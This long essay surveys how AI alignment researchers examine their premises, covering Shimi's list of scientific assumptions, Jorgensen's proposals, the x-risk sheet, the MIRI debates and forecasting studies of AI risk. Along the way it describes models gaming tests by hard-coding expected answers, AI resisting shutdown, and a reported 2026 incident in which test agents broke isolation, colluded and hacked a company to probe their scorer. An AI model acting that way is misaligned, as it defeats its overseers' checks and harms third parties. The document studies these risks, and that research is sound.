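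Direct access means researchers can experiment on the thing they study, as they can with fluids or brains. Alignment researchers lacked it in 2022 because nobody had a system that could reshape the world to the degree that worries them, and they still dispute how far newer systems have changed this. Geologists and archaeologists also lack direct access, because they study the past.

Shimi used the Apollo programme to illustrate iteration, the assumption that people can safely try again after a failure. The main engines of the Saturn V rocket caused violent vibrations, secondary engines blew up, and metal sheets warped in simulated space conditions. Engineers tested the parts, fixed what broke and tested them again, but people may not get a second attempt with a powerful enough AI.

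Shimi uses "relaxed ergodicity" to mean that we can estimate what a system will do later by averaging over what it might do now. This works for gas in a box, but it fails when something is looking for one particular outcome. Suppose a safe has a million possible codes. If people try a thousand different codes at random, the chance that it opens is one in a thousand. A burglar who tries every code will certainly open it, which an average over random attempts would not predict.

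Closedness is the assumption that researchers can study something in isolation. It can fail in computer security, where an attacker may recover the key to a theoretically sound cipher by measuring the chip's power use, which the security proof did not cover. A strongly optimising AI might look for similar routes outside what researchers had analysed.

The last assumption is that a system responds to an intervention in a straightforward way. Shimi calls it "Newtonian", because in Newton's mechanics we can add up the forces on an object and calculate where it will go. The assumption often fails for cancer. When a drug blocks some of a tumour's signalling pathways, the tumour can adapt by relying on others. Similarly, if the company in the software example forbids its model to edit the tests, the model might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

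The failure of one assumption can also undermine another. If nobody knows the limits of what a system could do, nobody can say how bad a failed first attempt would be, so iteration is no longer safe. Without safe iteration, researchers need a solution before the dangerous system runs, so they cannot wait until they have direct access to it. A system that exploits things outside the researchers' model, or gets around their interventions, also has more ways to make an improbable future happen, so averages over its present behaviour become less reliable.

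The list makes the transfer premise more precise by separating the reasons someone might doubt it. One person may doubt closedness because she thinks a stronger system will notice features of the world that the experiment left out. Another may doubt the Newtonian assumption because he thinks training away one kind of cheating will produce another. An experiment in a more realistic setting could address the first doubt without addressing the second.

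### Debate over the list

Shimi asked readers to debate whether the assumptions hold rather than accept that they fail. He worried that researchers would rely on them without noticing. In an appendix, he wrote that Conjecture expected all six to fail by default, and that researchers would therefore have to solve alignment without them or find a way to make some version of them true.

A commenter on Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* first asked whether the listed assumptions were those of AI developers, alignment researchers, the AI systems themselves or Shimi. After finishing the post, the commenter understood that they were the standard assumptions of science, and suggested naming each item after the difficulty instead, such as "lack of direct access".

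The "Newtonian" premise caused the most trouble. Shimi had already said in a footnote that he was least satisfied with this name and description. Although he had written the premise down with examples, careful readers interpreted it differently. One asked whether he meant that complex systems are hard to predict, or that a strong optimiser will find any path left open. Another thought he was trying to describe an AI's self-interest. People suggested "linear", "thermodynamic" and "predictable dynamics" instead.

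The exchange over boundedness went better. One reader said that much of his optimism rested on rejecting Shimi's view. He argued that people have already optimised the world a great deal through engineering, and that it is far from certain that a superintelligence could do things people cannot. Someone replied that it would not need to if, within a year or two, it learned to do things that people would need a hundred years to work out and defend against. How quickly a system could gain an advantage is a more useful subject of disagreement than the original one, because someone can hold a view on it without knowing the ultimate limits of intelligence.

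### When no experiment can decide

Two months after Shimi's essay, the forum user ojorgensen posted *Disagreements about Alignment*, which argued that the field would not resolve its disputes about premises unless some people set out to do so. Jorgensen was still forming views about AI safety and warned readers that the argument might rest on a misunderstanding. The post remains one of the clearest arguments for examining premises as a separate task.

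Jorgensen's argument starts from an idealised account of science, in which rival theories predict different results, scientists run the experiment, and the worse theory gradually loses its supporters. For example, in the late nineteenth century, physicists studied the light that hot objects give off and the way light knocks electrons out of metal. Classical mechanics could not correctly predict the results. Physicists adopted quantum mechanics for small scales because it eventually could, and nobody had to organise a review of the premises of classical mechanics. Kuhn and Lakatos would have found this account too simple, but Jorgensen needed only the claim that experiments eventually lead scientists to abandon bad theories.

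Alignment researchers may not get the experiment that would do this. No AGI existed in 2022 for them to test their methods on, and their first attempt with one might have to succeed, a point Christiano accepted in his 2022 exchange with Yudkowsky. For example, two researchers can disagree about whether people will ever be able to interpret the inner workings of a system more capable than they are, and still agree about every system studied so far.

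The severity of the problem depends on how far the transfer premise holds. If methods that align weaker systems also align AGI, researchers can evaluate them with ordinary tests and will probably come to agree. At the other extreme, success on weaker systems is no evidence that a method will work on AGI. Jorgensen placed most researchers between these views and thought that their disagreement about transfer was perhaps the biggest obstacle to a sound field. Optimists could announce that they had solved alignment while pessimists saw no reason to believe them.

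Jorgensen wanted researchers to understand what each agenda assumes and to agree on statements such as "if this agenda succeeds, it will have meaningfully helped to align an AGI". They could still disagree about which agenda was most promising or most likely to succeed. Jorgensen did not want everyone to work on the same thing, and dropped the word "paradigmatic" from earlier drafts because it suggested too rigid a field.

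Even for this limited agreement, researchers need a common idea of what alignment is. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a 2026 position paper, distinguishes three concepts of alignment and argues that a realistic measure can advance one while working against another. It attributes this tension partly to different views of the main threat. Two researchers might therefore agree on what an agenda would achieve and still disagree about whether that would help with alignment.

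### The transfer premise in numbers

Suppose Dana and Emil both think there is a 0.3 chance that a new training method would work on systems far stronger than today's. Researchers then test it on current systems, and it passes. If transfer holds, a method passes only if it would also work on the stronger systems, so the probability rises to 1. Otherwise, they learn nothing from the test, and the probability stays at 0.3.

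Dana is 90 per cent sure that transfer holds, so her new estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. Emil is only 10 per cent sure, so his is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. They began with the same estimate, saw the same result and did the arithmetic correctly. A failed test would also have left them with different estimates, because Dana's would have fallen almost to zero.

| | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
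|---|---|---|---|
| Dana (90% sure of transfer) | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Emil (10% sure of transfer) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Repeating the test would not bring their estimates closer together, because the first pass already settles the question if transfer holds, and further passes are uninformative if it does not. An argument or experiment about transfer itself would do more. If it raised Emil's confidence in transfer from 10 to 50 per cent, his estimate for the method would rise from 0.37 to 0.65.

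These figures assume that Dana and Emil learn nothing about transfer when the method passes the test. That is right only if the method was equally likely to pass whether or not transfer holds. Suppose weak systems are so easy to train that nine methods in ten would pass without transfer, but only three in ten would pass with it. A pass is then weak evidence against transfer. Dana's confidence in transfer falls from 0.9 to 0.75, and her estimate for the method ends at about 0.83 instead of 0.93. So even an optimist about transfer has a reason to want tests that are hard to pass.

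Jorgensen's target is more demanding than it looks. Success on current systems raises Dana's estimate by 0.63, which she considers a large contribution, but it raises Emil's by only 0.07. They cannot agree on how much this kind of success would help until they roughly agree about transfer. They can already agree on the conditional result "if transfer holds, this method works", and Emil can use it in his own research on when transfer fails. A company that would release a system only if its method had at least a 0.9 chance of working needs more than this conditional result, because it would release the system on Dana's estimate and hold it back on Emil's.

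### Knowledge about systems that do not exist yet

In an earlier essay, Shimi had compared alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet, so nobody can collect samples from patients or try drugs on them. He used the term "epistemic strategy" for a way of producing knowledge. Mathematicians use proof, while scientists build a model, make a prediction and test it. Engineers often try something, see how it fails and correct it. Alignment researchers have to adapt these strategies or find others, and Shimi thought they often misunderstood each other because they did not say which strategy they were using.

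One of his examples was the argument that most goals give a capable AI a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Alex Turner and colleagues made this argument precise for simple mathematical environments. They took a goal, which assigns rewards to states of the world, and shuffled the rewards among the states to produce many variants. In environments with certain symmetries, the best way to pursue most of the variants involves gaining power.

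Shimi compared this to the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best solution to problems such as how to divide a factory's materials among its products. Its running time grows exponentially in the worst case, yet it is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why by showing that the slow cases are isolated, so adding a little random noise to one almost always produces a problem the algorithm can solve quickly. Shimi thought that goals without dangerous side effects were isolated in the same way, except that these are the cases people want to find.

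According to the argument, safe goals are rare among the variants, which suggests that they are hard to hit. The argument doesn't establish how likely people are to choose a dangerous goal. It can also be right even if some goals are harmless, so a critic can't refute it by finding one. A better objection would be that developers don't choose goals in anything like this way.

Jorgensen considered whether such strategies might make a separate study of premises unnecessary, and concluded that they would not. An engineer whose machine works need not worry about which of her assumptions were true, but a researcher who uses such a strategy to reason about an AGI gets no such confirmation. For example, John Wentworth's selection theorems describe what kinds of agent a given selection pressure will produce in a given environment. The proof may be correct while the environment is too idealised for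 the result to apply to real ones, or "most of the time" in the theorem may not match how often things happen in practice. Proving more theorems of the same kind would not reveal either problem.

One philosopher of science, writing on the same forums, doubted that alignment is so unusual. She suspected that it looks unique mainly to the people working on it, much as everyone feels that their own self is unlike any other. In her field, she had seen that theory came before observation in most of the history of science. She had asked people how to speed up research, and the best answer she had found was the most obvious one, to build more models, test them and do more empirical work. She granted that alignment has an extreme form of a common problem, because researchers cannot observe the technology they are trying to make safe.

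This is closer to Shimi's view than it first appears, since he also found each difficulty in other fields. But those fields have evidence that alignment lacks. A geologist cannot rerun the formation of a mountain range, but she can dig up a rock that contradicts her theory of it. Alignment researchers cannot yet examine the future systems their theories are about. The philosopher's advice is still good for anyone who, like Dana, thinks present systems are a fair sample of future ones. Emil doubts that they are, and the advice to "do more empirical work" assumes it.

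### A questionnaire for research papers

The simplest remedy Jorgensen proposed was for researchers to state their assumptions more clearly. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already made one attempt at this in June 2022, when *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* introduced a questionnaire that researchers could attach to their papers. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The "x-risk sheet" has fifteen questions, seven that require a written answer and eight with a box to tick for yes. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers as examples.

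The first questions are about how the work is supposed to reduce existential risk, directly or indirectly. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that accidents in complex systems seldom have a single root cause, so they did not want to require a direct chain from a piece of research to a prevented disaster. In their view, work that makes a safety feature cheaper or improves an organisation's attitude to safety may matter as much as work on a particular failure. This makes the form fairer to indirect research, but it also makes the answers harder to check, because almost any work on safety might improve attitudes.

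One tick-box on the form covers assumptions. Authors should tick it if their findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, have not been demonstrated on leading-edge tasks or models, or are highly sensitive to training settings. The tick does not show which of the three applies or what the assumption is. In their notes on the form, Hendrycks and Mazeika explain that such research is less likely to influence how AI develops, and that untested proposals have relatively low expected value because plausible ideas are abundant.

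An agent foundations paper would almost always need this box ticked. The experimenters in the software example tested their method on a large current model, so they could leave it empty. But if their result is meant to apply to much stronger systems, it also rests on the strong assumption that it will transfer to them. They could explain this under the general questions about how the work reduces risk or what remains uncertain, but no question requires it. The form counts distance from present systems as a weakness in mathematical work but has no item for an experiment's distance from future systems.

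The second half of the form, where researchers assess whether their work improves safety more than AI's general capabilities, relies on another premise. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought that greater capability could make a system either safer or more dangerous, so safety researchers should avoid adding to it. They gave the example of anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike any a system has seen before. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a researcher could improve the safety score just by building a better classifier. To show progress on safety in particular, she would need to improve detection while leaving accuracy about the same.

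That is a sensible check, but it favours some agendas over others. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that training language models on users' preferences can amount to making them more generally intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. Some researchers believe that they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that researchers could already study plenty of neglected problems and that other people would advance capabilities anyway. They may be right, but a researcher who disagrees still has to fill in a form on which her strategy counts against her.

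Forum readers worried more about how institutions would use the sheets. One feared that university staff would look at the ticks and approve. Someone who worked for Hendrycks, writing without his review, agreed that people would exploit safety questionnaires but thought a standard form would still help. Researchers whose papers were mainly about capabilities would have to admit it or make a contorted argument that others could attack. Critics could also challenge a specific answer, instead of whatever the researchers chose to mention in a blog post. The employee suggested requiring the sheets only from researchers who said their papers were about AI safety or sought money for safety work. That year, the organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, set aside $50,000 for researchers who adequately explained how their papers related to existential risk.

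Jorgensen called the sheets a nice start but wanted authors to go much further. For instance, some researchers hope to detect whether a model is deceiving people by examining its inner workings. Jorgensen wanted them to explain why this should work on an AGI that is trying to hide its deception. Emil could use their explanation, but he would learn from a tick only that some assumption existed.

### Premises that authors do not notice

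A questionnaire can collect only the assumptions its respondents know about. Before anyone thought of the picture frame as a counterexample, no mathematician could have listed "the solid has no holes" as an assumption.

In September 2022 Shimi and two colleagues at Conjecture described a way to look for such premises by interviewing researchers. They had first asked a handful of people, including Demski, Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, where their work got stuck. The answers included running experiments, turning intuitions into mathematics, combining separate insights and proving theorems. Shimi's team noticed that none of these activities seemed strictly necessary to produce knowledge. They suspected that some researchers no longer recognised some of their habits as choices and believed, for example, that they had to prove a statement to find out whether it was true. The team planned to point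 these habits out and offer alternatives from the history of science.

One reader objected that every historical case the team cited involved at least one of the activities on the list, so the cases might equally show that those activities are important. Another warned that changing a researcher's method would cause friction at first, because other parts of the work would have adapted to the old one. Shimi agreed that replacing a method outright was premature. He wanted to start by making researchers aware of their habits and showing them that other approaches had worked. The team planned to try this with Conjecture's interpretability researchers and the members of an incubator it was running.

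### Critics, summaries and meetings

Someone with no stake in a premise may find it easier to spot. Jorgensen suggested assigning people to attack an agenda's theory of change, the chain of steps by which the research is supposed to reduce risk. Computer security firms call this red-teaming. The critics would consult the agenda's leading researchers only if they found a flaw that seemed worth discussing, so the exercise would take little of the leaders' time.

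Stuart Armstrong's work on learning human values was a model for this. Some researchers hoped that an AI could infer what people want by watching what they do. Armstrong showed that the same behaviour fits any values unless we also assume something about how people make mistakes. Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Armstrong challenged a premise using ordinary technical research, and anyone who still wants to infer values from behaviour can use his result to see which further assumption they need.

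Few agendas are easy to attack in this way. Jorgensen wondered how many people fully understood Christiano's agenda. Critics might first need distillations, which are shorter and clearer accounts of existing research that bring out its assumptions. Newcomers need them too. Much of the debate about assumptions took place in forum comments, and a newcomer who gave up on those and read machine learning journals instead might never see it. A journal or newsletter about the foundations of different agendas could help, though Jorgensen acknowledged that one group's opinions might dominate it and was not fond of any specific version of the idea.

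Another possibility was an annual conference where participants would ask why a researcher's method should work even in the best case, and which step the others rejected, rather than look for common ground. Jorgensen could not tell whether this would be productive or just frustrating, and compared it to the Polymath projects, in which mathematicians solved difficult problems together. The comparison is rather hopeful, since mathematicians who disagree about an approach can eventually check a finished proof, while people at this conference would be meeting because they had no such check.

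### Refine

If nobody knows which premises are right, it makes sense to have researchers start from many different ones. Shimi tried to do this in 2022 with Refine, an incubator at Conjecture. He wanted it to produce researchers with their own, radically different agendas, and he looked for resourceful people who thought in ways unusual in the field. The forum's list of posts about Refine includes one by Paul Bricman, a participant, on testing alignment proposals against risk scenarios, and one by another participant on what would happen if people approached AI safety as a technical engineering safety problem.

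Shimi reported on the first group that November in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. By his own standard, none of the five participants had reached the target. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment directly. All five had found the programme valuable. Together they had written about 25 posts, and several established researchers thought the participants had come to understand the alignment problem deeply.

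He blamed the result mainly on how he had run the programme. Conjecture had advertised on websites and chat groups for rationalists and effective altruists, overlapping communities that already supplied many of the field's members, so it was unlikely to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. The selection process had not favoured strongly enough people who could generate their own ideas, correct their mistakes and cope with working alone. During the programme, participants mostly received feedback on their ideas and discussed epistemological vigilance and a related account of why alignment is hard. Shimi thought they should have spent more time early on learning about existing research and finding flaws in different models of the problem.

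Refine was supposed to produce new starting points, but its participants spent much of their time on their organiser's own account of the problem. This may also have limited the range of starting points, since people who have absorbed six reasons why ordinary research fails in alignment are less likely to start by assuming that it works.

Other people judged Refine less harshly. One reader expected few radically new agendas even from a perfectly run programme and thought Refine had been far too short. If each participant in an excellent programme had a one in ten chance of producing such an agenda, the chance that none of the five would succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Refine's result of none out of five is therefore weak evidence about whether incubators can work.

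Shimi decided against a second group anyway. Other programmes were training new alignment researchers well, and he had come to doubt that goal. He thought that by training people who might find the right approach, he was leaving the hardest question, what actually needs to be done, to the next generation, and he preferred to work on it himself.

### The cost of examining premises

Jorgensen conceded that all this could do harm. Overly severe critics might persuade the field to abandon a good approach before anyone had developed it. This is more likely if researchers defer to a few respected people, because then one person's bad judgement can be enough to sink an approach. It might also be easier to judge a method once it exists. Someone who doubts a combination of techniques today might be convinced after seeing developers apply it to an actual AGI before release, and then years of earlier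 argument would have achieved little. And perhaps nobody can find firm foundations for any promising agenda.

While people examine premises, they are not developing alignment methods. Suppose five researchers out of a hundred spend a year on it. They make up for the lost time if they save the others a total of at least five years on agendas that could never have succeeded, provided the others spend those years on work as useful as what the five gave up. That seems achievable if many agendas rest on false premises, but if most are sound, the five have only slowed the field down. Jorgensen hoped to reduce the lost time by leaving the task to people other than the field's top researchers.

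Several readers thought this was unrealistic. One pointed out that young biologists start with routine laboratory work and usually learn to judge whole research programmes only after years of carrying them out. Another agreed that only established alignment researchers could do the job well, but thought the research they were already doing was too valuable to interrupt. The first reader also argued that comparing agendas mattered little while funders had enough money to support almost every plausible one. Jorgensen replied that even with enough money, the field was short of people, so anyone working on a hopeless agenda could have been working on a better one. The reader accepted this.

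The reader who did not want to interrupt senior researchers proposed saving effort by working only on the transfer question instead of trying to assess every agenda, because the answer would show whether ordinary experiments were enough. This reader also expected the question to become easier, since it would be surprising if evidence from systems just short of AGI suddenly stopped applying to AGI itself. Jorgensen agreed that transfer was the key question but doubted that anyone could answer it in general. It might be easier to ask how much evidence a particular agenda, such as interpretability, gives about an AGI, though researchers would then have to answer this for each agenda.

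## 2021 to 2025: What happened when opponents compared their premises

Some opponents had argued in public for months before Jorgensen suggested a conference for them. Others later tried more organised methods. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them look for questions whose answers could change their minds. In 2025 two groups of writers with very different expectations of AI wrote down what they agreed on.

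### The MIRI conversations

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky and Soares held a series of discussions with people who doubted parts of their case, including Ngo, Christiano, Shah and Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster at the foundation Open Philanthropy. They wrote to each other on Discord, a chat service, often for hours, and MIRI published the transcripts over the following months. The sessions had a topic and sometimes a moderator, but hardly any other procedure.

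Ngo and Yudkowsky started with the difficulty of alignment. Yudkowsky argued that any AI powerful enough to protect the world from other AIs must be very good at finding plans that lead to a chosen outcome. Such a planner, like the broom in Soares's talk, would have a reason to resist being switched off. Ngo asked what this theory of planning had correctly predicted in advance, which is close to the test Lakatos proposed.

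Yudkowsky compared himself to a physicist looking at drawings of a perpetual motion machine. The physicist may not know which wheel will stop, but she knows the machine can't keep running. Ngo objected that physicists trust the conservation of energy because it has passed many precise tests, and he did not think the theory of planning had a comparable record. They never agreed on how much confidence the theory deserved.

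### A dispute about sudden progress

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of their time debating whether AI would improve smoothly until it became dangerous or make a sudden jump in capability. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and their descendants reached the Moon, while chimpanzees developed no comparable technology. A fairly small change in design had an enormous effect, and he expected AI to cross a similar threshold.

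Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting animals for their skill at technology, so an easy improvement could go unused for a very long time. Companies do try to make AI useful, and customers will pay for a slightly better version. He therefore expected someone to build a mediocre version of any valuable system before anyone built an excellent one.

Yudkowsky doubted that markets work so well. He also expected regulation to keep early AI out of much of the economy, so a dangerous system could arrive before growth figures showed anything unusual. Christiano had defined gradual progress by how fast the world economy doubles, but waiting for that data could not settle the disagreement, because if Yudkowsky was right, everyone would be dead before anyone could check it.

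Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction about the next few years that they disagreed on, but had trouble finding one. Christiano expected existing trends to continue. Yudkowsky's theory was mostly about what happens once a system is capable enough, so it gave him no strong reason to bet against the trends before then.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found that their forecasts differed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

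Yudkowsky had considered an AI gold medal at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so the result should roughly double the odds an onlooker gives to Yudkowsky's view. That would move someone from 50 per cent to 67, or from 10 per cent to 18. Christiano had written in 2022 that a gold medal would raise his own probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30 per cent to about 50. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's view would have gained much less support, because he had given that outcome 92 per cent and Yudkowsky up to 84.

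But smooth progress at a faster rate would also have produced the medal, so the medal doesn't show that AI progress comes in jumps. Christiano had separately given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, and neither model solved it.

The dispute about jumps has stayed roughly where it was. Christiano and Yudkowsky understood each other well enough to explain why most of the tests they thought of would fail, and their one clear bet took almost four years to settle.

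### Lists of agreements

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gave 43 reasons to expect catastrophe. Christiano answered two weeks later with *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed on many points, including that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, that people might not agree on the danger until it was already serious, and that many alignment projects did not address the main difficulties.

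Christiano also accepted that the first critical attempt would have to succeed, but complained that Yudkowsky often treated this as if nobody could learn anything useful from earlier failures. A space agency may get only one attempt at landing a probe on Mars, for example, but it can first test the parachutes over a desert. The remaining dispute is whether earlier AI failures would be similar enough to the critical attempt for their lessons to apply, which is again the transfer premise.

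That August, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team published their anonymized opinions of Yudkowsky's list. They recorded how far they agreed with each argument and added comments. They largely accepted that an unaligned superintelligence could take over, and that a trained system may end up with goals other than those its training rewarded. They mostly rejected the claim that somebody would have to perform a "pivotal act", a single drastic action that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. They were divided over whether companies and governments could cooperate well enough to make such an act unnecessary.

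Eight people from one team cannot represent the field, but their list is easier to use than a long transcript. It shows that they accepted much of Yudkowsky's technical case but disagreed with him about politics. An experiment on how models learn goals would therefore do little to settle that disagreement.

### Twenty-two people and two months

In the open discussions, participants had to notice for themselves where they really differed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to search for these differences with a set procedure and a way of scoring the results. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree about a subject study it together.

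The Forecasting Research Institute had run a tournament in 2022 for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for concern, or that the people presenting those arguments were not the best advocates. The new study was partly a test of these explanations.

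Eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the tournament. They had all put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. The organisers also chose eleven "concerned" participants whom they expected to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10 per cent. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study, and then looked more widely for safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Because participants were chosen for their disagreement, the size of the gap between the groups is not a measure of how divided either profession is.

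For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each of them had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. They summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes that would be settled by 2030. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas. They spent ten minutes each on forecasts for 33 of these and about an hour each on four questions that were developed more fully.

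The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, partly because the organisers gave the sceptics extra reading on AI risk and question sessions with outside experts, and partly because the sceptics chose to spend longer on their forecasts. The study was therefore a better test of whether sceptics would change their views after hearing the case for concern than of whether concerned participants would change theirs after hearing the case against it.

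The forecasts of existential catastrophe hardly changed. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Highest sceptic | 3% | 2% |
| Lowest concerned participant | 4% | 2.4% |

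Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March, so at least half of the concerned group's movement came from the news rather than from their opponents. The last two rows show that the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group ended with nearly the same forecast, but they had been close from the start.

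A lack of understanding does not explain the result well, because in a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's arguments in a way that closely matched what the other had written. The sceptics said that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong. One concerned participant argued the reverse, that survival would require many things to go right. Either argument can yield a small probability if one multiplies enough steps together, as Ana and Ben did, so the estimate depends heavily on which outcome one breaks into steps. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer than two months.

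### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The organisers scored each question by how much a participant expected its answer to change her forecast. A question about a terrifying event scores low if nobody expects the event to happen. For example, suppose a participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and the chance of some reassuring event at 20 per cent. Her forecast will fall to 6.2 per cent if the event happens and rise to 29.7 per cent if it doesn't. The weighted average is still 25 per cent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). By the organisers' measure, learning whether the event happens would be worth about 5 per cent as much to her as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Half of the concerned participants had no question that scored higher than this. The median sceptic's best question scored almost 10 per cent.

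They also scored questions by how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. The best question on this score was whether ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The median pair on this score, one concerned participant and one sceptic, differed by 22.7 percentage points. Learning the answer should, on average, reduce the difference to about 21.5 points, or by around 5 per cent.

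The group medians help explain why the effect is so small. They do not describe any one person, so the figures in a row may not average out exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of catastrophe if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
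| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

A positive finding by METR would multiply the median sceptic's forecast by ten, but only from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. This fits what the sceptics said during the project, that theoretical arguments did not persuade them but real demonstrations would. Probability theory also limits how much movement a sceptic can expect. A sceptic at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently think she has a one in five chance of ending up at 1 per cent or more, because her forecast should then already be at least 0.2 per cent.

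Each group would change its estimate a lot if its own peers changed their minds, and much less if the other side's peers did. If respected alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group's median would fall to 6 per cent, from 20 per cent at the end of the study, and the sceptics' would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants expected people they trusted to change their minds only for good reasons. That is sensible, but it doesn't explain what would change the minds of those people.

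Several subjects that people often argue about were poor cruxes. The median member of either group would learn very little from finding out whether the American economy grows by more than 4 per cent a year, or whether AI writes academic articles and popular apps without help. The most useful questions for the concerned group were often about alignment research, while the most useful ones for the sceptics were more often about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Research that reassured one group could therefore be irrelevant to the other.

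The groups were closer on what might happen after 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40 per cent. Both groups were almost sure that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median year they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

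Much of the disagreement was therefore about how long people would have to respond. The wording may also explain some of the gap between the dates, as with Ana and Ben's fourth condition. One reader of the study asked whether it would count if humans took the advice of AI systems that truly represented their interests.

When Rosenberg and colleagues published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, they changed the subtitle to refer to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration instead of its "potential and pitfalls". Researchers in other fields report more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34 per cent said that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said nobody had, and about 41 per cent gave answers too complicated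 to classify. One said their studies had shown when each side's intuition held, a conditional result that didn't require either scholar to give up a theory. But those scholars could run the experiment they had disagreed about, while the forecasters had to wait until 2030.

### What has happened to the METR question

ARC Evals began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and became independent as METR. The question about it is still open, and one reader could not tell what "avoiding shutdown" required in its wording. An AI might only need to rent computers from several cloud companies and start a new copy whenever somebody stopped one, or it might have to break into secured private machines, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers.

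The most relevant event so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested on hacking broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

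This is much closer to the demonstrations the sceptics had asked for than anything available in 2023. But it does not answer the question as written, because breaking into a company is different from surviving a determined attempt at shutdown. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had traced the attack to them.

The median concerned participant gave a 25 per cent chance that METR would make the finding by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 1 per cent. If METR does make it, the odds that the concerned group understands the next few years better should rise by a factor of 25, compared with a factor of two from the Olympiad bet. If it doesn't, the odds should shift towards the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.3 (0.99 ÷ 0.75). Neither result would show which group is right about catastrophe by 2100, since a group could be good at predicting AI's abilities but bad at predicting what people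 will do about them.

### A statement that opponents wrote together

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both appeared in April 2025 and quickly became the standard examples of opposite views. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, who expect AI to change the world as electricity did, through decades of gradual adoption.

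In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen (one of the *AI 2027* authors) and Nicholas Carlini (a machine learning researcher) attended. They tried to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised when they couldn't. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two sides shared, using this and other conversations. Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland rewrote it several times until all were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

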